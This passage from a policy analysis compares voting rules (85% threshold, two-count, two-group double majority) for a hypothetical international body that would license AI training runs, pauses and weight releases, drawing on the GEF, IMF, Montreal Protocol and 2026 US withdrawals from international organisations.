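| Allow the release of weights | no release | keep a rival's model closed | keep any model closed |
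| Share access and profits | holders keep them | keep its own | turn down a poor offer |
| Admit a new holder | the groups stay the same | keep out a challenger | keep a strong member in their group |
| Amend the rules | the old rules stay | keep its veto | keep their power to block |

Under the 85% rule, H1, H2 and H3 have exactly 85 points, so they could license one another's runs even if everyone else objected. H1 and H2 would each need the other's consent, which encourages them to trade approvals. Under the two-count rule, H2 could never win a licence without H1, but H1 could win one without H2, so licensing would help H1 keep its lead. Of the three rules, only the two-group rule requires H1 to win over many non-holders without also giving it control over its rivals' runs. H1 would need the support of at least six non-holders, or seven if one holder objected.

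Suppose 13 of the 14 states want to pause all training and H1 does not. The pause passes under the two-group rule and fails under the other two. If H2 also opposes the pause, it fails under all three rules, so the other 12 states cannot stop the two leading developers once training has begun.

Who controls the end of a pause depends on whether it continues or expires by default. If a pause lasts until members vote to lift it, then under the 85% rule H2 could keep H1's developers idle by voting against lifting it. If the pause expires after 90 days unless members renew it, H1 could end it by voting against renewal. Governments that agree on a pause would also have to agree on which default applies.

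The body could allow deployment by default and keep the power to suspend it. However, a vote cannot undo the release of a model's weights, which is a strong argument for requiring permission before a developer publishes them.

Non-holders may not want to block releases. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and poorer countries can use them cheaply. The power to block releases would not help non-holders obtain one. Even if H2's developer wanted to publish a model and all ten non-holders agreed, H1 could block it alone under the 85% and two-count rules, or with one other holder under the two-group rule.

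**Access and profits.** Blocking a decision on sharing doesn't help non-holders either, unless they can link it to another decision. Under the two-group rule, five of them could refuse licences until the holders agreed to share. They could not make that threat under the 85% rule, and under the two-count rule they would need a sixth state. A treaty could instead fix the non-holders' share in advance and let the holders withhold it only by winning a vote.

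If a non-holder moves into the holders' group, there are five holders and nine non-holders. A majority of holders is still three, so two of them can no longer block a decision by themselves. Each existing holder's share of the power falls from 9.7% to 7.9%, while each remaining non-holder's rises from 6.1% to 6.7%. H1 and H2 can block the promotion by voting against it. The two-count rule has no such groups. Under that rule, a new holder would gain points but very little power while H1 kept its veto.

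**Amendments.** A fixed limit on training operations weakens as methods improve because, as Scher and colleagues point out, developers can train steadily better models with the same number of operations. A state that blocks every change to the limit therefore gets a looser rule each year. To prevent this, the treaty could lower the limit automatically unless members voted to keep it. The original Montreal Protocol similarly scheduled a cut in CFCs that would take effect unless the parties decided otherwise.

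### Should different decisions have different rules?

International organisations already use different voting rules for different decisions. The strictest rules usually cover money, security or amendments, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*. For AI, the best reason to vary the rules is that some mistakes are harder for states to correct than others. A developer can still start a delayed training run later, with some loss, but nobody can recall a released model.

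This favours requiring permission for very large training runs and for the release of weights, under the two-group rule, so that either holders or non-holders can refuse. Licence applications would often fail, so the requirement should cover only models dangerous enough to justify the delay. H1 would also be hard to persuade, because it can now train without asking anyone.

An emergency pause needs a much lower voting threshold. Galbraith analyzes procedures like the Iran snapback by who can trigger them, on what grounds, and how long they take to work. An AI treaty might let two holders and five non-holders suspend a training run for thirty days if evaluators had found a specified danger. Renewing the suspension would need the full two-group majority. States would meet the lower threshold in 43% of the possible ways their votes could split, compared with 7% for the full majority.

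H1 could not block such a suspension alone, and the non-holders could not impose one without support from two holders. States could abuse this rule by triggering a second suspension on the day the first expires, so the treaty would have to require new evidence for the second one. Galbraith thinks the single-state trigger was justified in the Iran deal despite its drawbacks, but would normally want a higher threshold for fairness.

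Deadlock is more tolerable for decisions about money, such as grants from a chip-sharing fund, than for licensing decisions. The double-majority rule, with voting weights based on contributions, would therefore suit such a fund better, although the largest contributor might have a veto.

Fitting the weights to the decision is an old idea. O'Neill and Peleg took their double majority from a dispute in Kremsier, a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia, where a candidate for office needed a majority of both the members and the money they contributed. Forty of the 45 members supported one man, but the five opponents paid 60% of the tithes. Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal upheld the rule, but found that the candidate had both majorities once the money was counted for this particular post, because part of the salary would come from a fund to which the poorer members had contributed more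 than their usual share.

Krochmal's solution also shows the main danger of using different rules, which is that whoever chooses the measure can choose the winner. Governments would argue over which rule applied before they argued over the decision. For example, a limit on runs above 10^26 operations could be classed as a licence condition, a pause or an amendment, and H1 would argue for whichever gave it a veto.

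Separate rules can also undermine each other. At the WTO, no single state can prevent a panel from hearing a case. But a state that loses can appeal, and there are no judges to hear the appeal because appointing them requires consensus. An AI body could have the same problem if suspending a run were easy but appointing the evaluators required H1's consent.

Another argument for using one voting rule for all decisions is that it would strengthen non-holders' bargaining position. If they had the same power to block every decision, they could approve a licence in exchange for access to the model. If they had a strong vote on licences but none on profits, they could still offer that exchange, but they could not stop the holders from changing the profit terms later.

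A single rule for all six decisions would also be easier to negotiate. O'Neill and Peleg argue that a threshold of one half is hard to bargain over because no other number is as natural. Setting a different threshold for each decision would give governments many more numbers to dispute.

Posner and Sykes suggest a different way to account for states caring more about some decisions than others. Under *quadratic voting*, a state can use credits to cast extra votes on a decision, but the number of credits it needs is the square of the number of votes it casts. If H1 spent 100 credits against a pause, it would get ten votes. Ten non-holders spending four credits each would get 20 votes for a total of 40 credits. This gives more weight to widely shared concerns and makes it harder for one state to dominate. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new or unusual to adopt. It is also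 awkward for AI, because a state with a great deal at stake in a dangerous run could save its credits for the vote on that run.

Two or three procedures are probably enough: prior permission for irreversible actions, quick temporary suspension for emergencies, and an ordinary vote for money and administration. The treaty should specify in advance when each applies, based on measurable facts such as the size of a training run or whether a developer intends to publish the weights. In unclear cases, independent judges could choose the procedure. Vacancies among the judges should be filled automatically from an agreed list so that no state could leave the court empty.

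## What happens when the groups disagree or a leading state leaves?

The IMF's board has preferred consensus to voting from the start. In 1946 it asked its chair to identify the "sense of the meeting" instead of taking a vote, according to the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings*. Records up to 2011 show no formal vote by the Multilateral Fund's committee or the GEF's Council. More broadly, Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found an abrupt, widespread rise in decisions by consensus. A government negotiating an AI treaty might therefore question whether the voting rule is worth contesting.

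### Counting votes that nobody casts

In a 1998 passage that Jakobeit quotes, the political economist Ngaire Woods writes that members of the Global Environment Facility reach consensus through "informal tallies" of how everyone would vote, based on what they say around the table.

Suppose that 50 states that have given 90% of the GEF's money support a proposal, and the other 136 oppose it. If only money counted, the chair could treat the objections as a minority view and look for a small concession. But the double majority also counts members, and the 50 states are only 27% of them. Everyone knows the proposal would fail a vote, so its supporters have to change it or drop it.

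*A note on decision-making reform in the IMF* (Woods, 2005) applies the same reasoning to the IMF. The G7, a group of seven large rich economies, then had just over 45% of the votes and needed the support of only one more director to pass an ordinary decision. African countries were a quarter of the members but had just over 4% of the votes, so the G7 had little reason to consult them. If decisions also needed the support of half the members, the G7 would have to find dozens of partners, and the large African constituencies would be obvious groups to approach first.

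The opposing view is that the people who prepare a decision matter more than the votes on it. Jakobeit reports that defenders of consensus at the World Bank say a good argument can win there even if its supporters would lose a vote. But winning an argument takes staff and preparation, which poorer members often lack. Directors also settle many matters in committees or separate negotiations before the board meets. The GEF's Council meets only twice a year, so its members have little chance to shape a proposal while officials are still drafting it.

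Woods accepts much of this. In 2005, one IMF director represented 24 African countries and might have had to follow 42 visits to review loan programmes, on top of the board's general business. The G7 countries also had an informal say in choosing senior managers, which gave the staff a reason to listen to those countries whatever the vote shares.

Payton (2010) finds that states in the voting minority push for consensus, whether or not they are major powers. They would gain nothing from consensus if it always gave the same result as a vote, so it probably wins them some concessions, though the expected vote count limits how large these can be.

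Votes are hard to separate from other kinds of influence because the governments with the most votes also tend to have the best-staffed offices and the closest ties to management. According to Global Policy's *World Bank governance reform. "Puppet on a string"?*, the World Bank president's reading of the board's consensus reflects both vote shares and the president's obligations to the US Treasury and others who backed the nomination.

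The best evidence would come from cases where one of these factors changes and the others stay the same. In April 2026 the World Bank's directors agreed to give the largest constituencies permanent research analysts without changing anyone's votes. If those constituencies now get more of what they ask for, expertise matters. A redistribution of IMF quotas would test the reverse, by changing votes but not expertise. Researchers could also search board minutes for meetings where most speakers took one side and most of the votes were on the other, and see which side the chair favoured.

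*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, finds that large economies can steer money to the partners they prefer in organisations where contributions bring votes, but finds no such pattern at more equal bodies such as the UN. This fits the view that votes matter. However, development banks and UN agencies also differ in what they pay for and who applies, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

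### Each extra majority is another way to block

Posner and Sykes, in a passage that Forethought quotes, treat the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off between the burden of reaching decisions and the harm to states from being outvoted. The best threshold is the one at which requiring another vote would increase the burden by as much as it reduced the harm.

Requiring more groups to agree reduces the number of proposals that pass, much as raising the threshold does. If each group would approve 80% of proposals and the groups judged independently, 80% would pass with one group, 64% with two and 41% with four. More would pass if the groups tended to agree.

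This trade-off works best where inaction is safe. If an AI body fails to decide, diplomats lose time, and training that continues in the meantime poses a danger.

Infrequent meetings can also delay decisions while the technology advances. By Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 reached its benchmark score around 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched it on 4 November. A council that met in June and December, like the GEF's, would not have met between those dates. If a member then asked for a formal vote in December, the GEF's procedure would normally postpone it until June. At the recent rate of growth, the world's AI computing capacity would increase by about 80% in those six months.

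The World Bank's directors avoid this problem by working in Washington all year. An AI body could have a resident board too, but frequent meetings would not help if the same states block a proposal every time.

### Ways out of a deadlock

One remedy is a threshold that falls with time, as Intelsat's did after 60 days. The table applies this remedy to the hypothetical body of four holders and ten non-holders, starting from the two-group rule. The last column gives the share of all possible divisions of the 14 states in which a proposal passes.

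| Days since the proposal | What it needs | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | ten states, including three holders and six non-holders | 7% |
| 31 to 60 | three holders and six non-holders | 12% |
| After 60 | two holders and five non-holders | 43% |

The first reduction achieves little because majorities of both groups already add up to nine states. After the second reduction, half of each group is enough. States that expect to win on day 61 have little reason to make concessions on day 20, unless waiting hurts them.

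A voting threshold that falls over time suits licences better than pauses. A developer that waits two months for a licence loses some time, so it has a reason to offer safeguards early. If a pause takes two months to approve, the training run may already have finished. The drawback of a falling threshold is that it makes licences easier to get in the end.

A small panel could issue temporary orders in emergencies. It might have two members chosen by the holders, two by the non-holders and a chair acceptable to both. If a 30-day stop needed four of the five votes, no single member could block it and neither group could impose it, even with the chair's support.

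States can also disagree about who sits on the panel. The Montreal Protocol's parties took eight months, until July 2026, to settle a dispute over the membership of their Implementation Committee, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). An emergency panel could not wait that long, so its old members should stay until the groups agree on new ones.

Making decisions lapse unless members renew them can also prevent deadlock from preserving a bad decision. Patteson (2026), in *World Bank's climate financing to expire amid Trump admin pressure*, reported that the Bank's climate financing would expire before July. The United States held about a sixth of the votes, so it could not have repealed the policy alone by an ordinary vote. Because the policy had an expiry date, the policy's opponents only had to prevent its renewal.

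Expiry dates could help non-holders if they applied to licences instead of pauses. A developer that needed a new licence every six months to run a model would have to keep enough states satisfied. This would not work for published weights, because the voting body can't disable copies on other people's computers.

### Why would a holder obey after losing?

No outside authority can make the United States or China carry out a pause. Maggi and Morelli, in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model voting among countries that can ignore the result. They find that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. A unanimous decision requires no country to act against its wishes at the time of the vote. Majority voting works better if members tend to agree, their governments are stable and the organisation has many decisions to make.

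A simplified version of the problem shows what a holder would have to weigh. Suppose that obeying costs it *c* this year, the organisation is worth *g* to it in each later year, and it values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before. If disobedience would end those benefits for good, the holder should obey when

*c* ≤ *g* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

If *g* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, the holder will accept a loss of up to 90. If it thinks the next year or two may decide the AI race, and *δ* is only 0.5, it will accept a loss of up to 10.

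An AI body would have many decisions to make, which favours majority voting. But the two main states that hold the technology are rivals, and either might think it could soon gain a decisive lead, which favours vetoes. If every holder could veto a pause, however, the body might never stop any of them.

The treaty can reduce what a holder loses by obeying or increase what it gains from membership. A holder loses less from a pause if the pause has a fixed end and if its rival must stop too, because the holder then keeps its lead. It gains more from membership if members get access to each other's chips and markets. Inspections also help, because a holder that suspects its rival of cheating will expect to lose its lead by obeying.

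The treaty could also require states to give a year's notice before leaving and to meet their obligations during that year. A holder that resigned to avoid a 90-day pause would still be bound by it, and could ignore the pause only by openly breaking the treaty. But fewer states might join, because even a powerful holder may want the freedom to leave, which Daßler and colleagues see as a form of insurance.

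### Earmarks instead of votes

A holder might accept equal votes if it could keep control in another way. *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (Graham and Serdaru, 2020) studied funds that pay for climate projects. At funds attached to development banks, where members expect states that give more money to have more influence, the rules include weighted voting. At funds in the UN system, where members expect equality, wealthy states sought permissive rules on *earmarking*, which lets donors specify how an organisation uses their money. Donors could then influence where the money went even if developing countries appeared to have equal power on the board.

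A holder could do the same with computing power. If it gave an international pool 100,000 chips but reserved 80,000 for countries of its choice, the members' votes would allocate only the other 20,000. A treaty could cap the reserved share, but the holder might then give fewer chips. The Multilateral Fund has a similar cap, which limits contributors' own projects to 20% of what they owe.

Graham and Serdaru's finding seems to conflict with *The Global Democratic Deficit*, which finds no evidence that UN bodies favour donors' partners. One possible explanation is that donors earmark money more for causes they care about than for friendly governments. But a holder choosing who gets scarce chips would probably care a good deal about whether a government is friendly.

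### American exits and unpaid money

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it, including the UN climate convention and organisations concerned with cotton, timber, lead and zinc. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites lost sovereignty, wasted money and poor results, and mentions the earlier decisions to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

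Many of the 66 had little power to impose anything on the United States, so a veto would not have answered these complaints. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. A notice period gives limited protection against a member that stops attending and paying.

The GEF, the Montreal Protocol and the Multilateral Fund are not on the list, although the president's review of other bodies was continuing. The United States holds one of the seven seats for industrialised countries on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee in 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Committee is still approving projects, and in July it approved $111 million for 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

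US funding is less certain than US membership. A House Republican bill for fiscal 2026 would have ended all US funding for the Montreal Protocol, according to E&E News' *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*, which described US withdrawal as unlikely. OpenOMB's *Global Environment Facility* shows that the US budget office deferred all $150.2 million available for the GEF in fiscal 2025 to the following year. The 2026 foreign affairs spending bill kept the GEF's funding level, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Fiscal Year 2026 Foreign Affairs Appropriations, Explained*.

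A US Treasury official also took part in talks on the GEF's current four-year round. Devex's *US makes priorities known at Global Environment Facility talks* quotes an anonymous source who called the prospect of further American contributions "positive but not certain." Pledges from all donors had passed $4.5 billion by November 2026, according to the GEF's *Governments announce additional $200 million to GEF family of funds at COP31*.

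The Global Environment Facility (GEF) counts past contributions when it allocates votes, so the United States could withhold new money, keep most of its votes, and have little need to leave. An AI treaty could prevent this by suspending the votes of members that stop paying or complying, but a suspended state that holds the technology might then leave.

A state can also apply pressure without a vote by threatening to leave. Patteson reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave the International Energy Agency a year to drop its net-zero agenda or lose the United States as a member. A state that holds the technology could make the same threat to an AI body whenever it expected to lose a vote.

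Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies did, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so fear of being outvoted can hardly explain why the two governments didn't sign. China joined WAICO, which gives it a single vote but has no power to restrict Chinese laboratories. Whether a state that holds the technology joins a body seems to depend more on what the body can do, and perhaps on who leads it, than on how many votes the state gets.

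### What non-holders can withhold

Developing countries won a double majority at the GEF because the industrialised countries needed their help. As Jakobeit explains, much of the danger to biodiversity and the climate lay in developing countries or came from them, and their governments would not act without new money. Their bargaining position had been much weaker in the debt crisis, when they needed help themselves. Non-holders' bargaining power over AI likewise depends on what the holders need from them.

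Chips and the machines that make them are probably the non-holders' strongest source of leverage, but only a few non-holders supply them. An embargo would also work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running. A laboratory that had planned to double its compute in seven months but could buy none in that time would end up with half of what it had planned. It could still run its current models but would develop the next ones more slowly. The supplier would lose sales and risk retaliation. Raw materials offer less leverage where buyers can stockpile them or find another source.

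Many more states could close their markets. Downloadable Chinese models make this threat easier to carry out against American companies, because local customers could use those models instead. But restricting market access is a poor way to stop dangerous weights from spreading when they can be downloaded, since anyone can copy them without buying anything.

Each state would prefer others to bear the losses from a boycott. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring all members to act together. For instance, if a holder ignored a pause, its companies would lose the right to sell AI services in every member state. The holder would know the penalty before deciding whether to comply, and no small country would have to confront it alone.

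Hosting data centres gives non-holders less leverage. A host government can cut the power to machines on its territory, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and companies can build their next data centre elsewhere.

Non-holders can also refuse to treat a holder's decisions as legitimate. This matters only to a government that wants their approval, and the American order to leave 66 bodies suggests that the present administration does not value such approval highly. China has founded an organisation whose standing depends on its other members, most of them in Asia and Africa. A threat by those members to leave would therefore probably matter more to China than a similar threat would to the United States.
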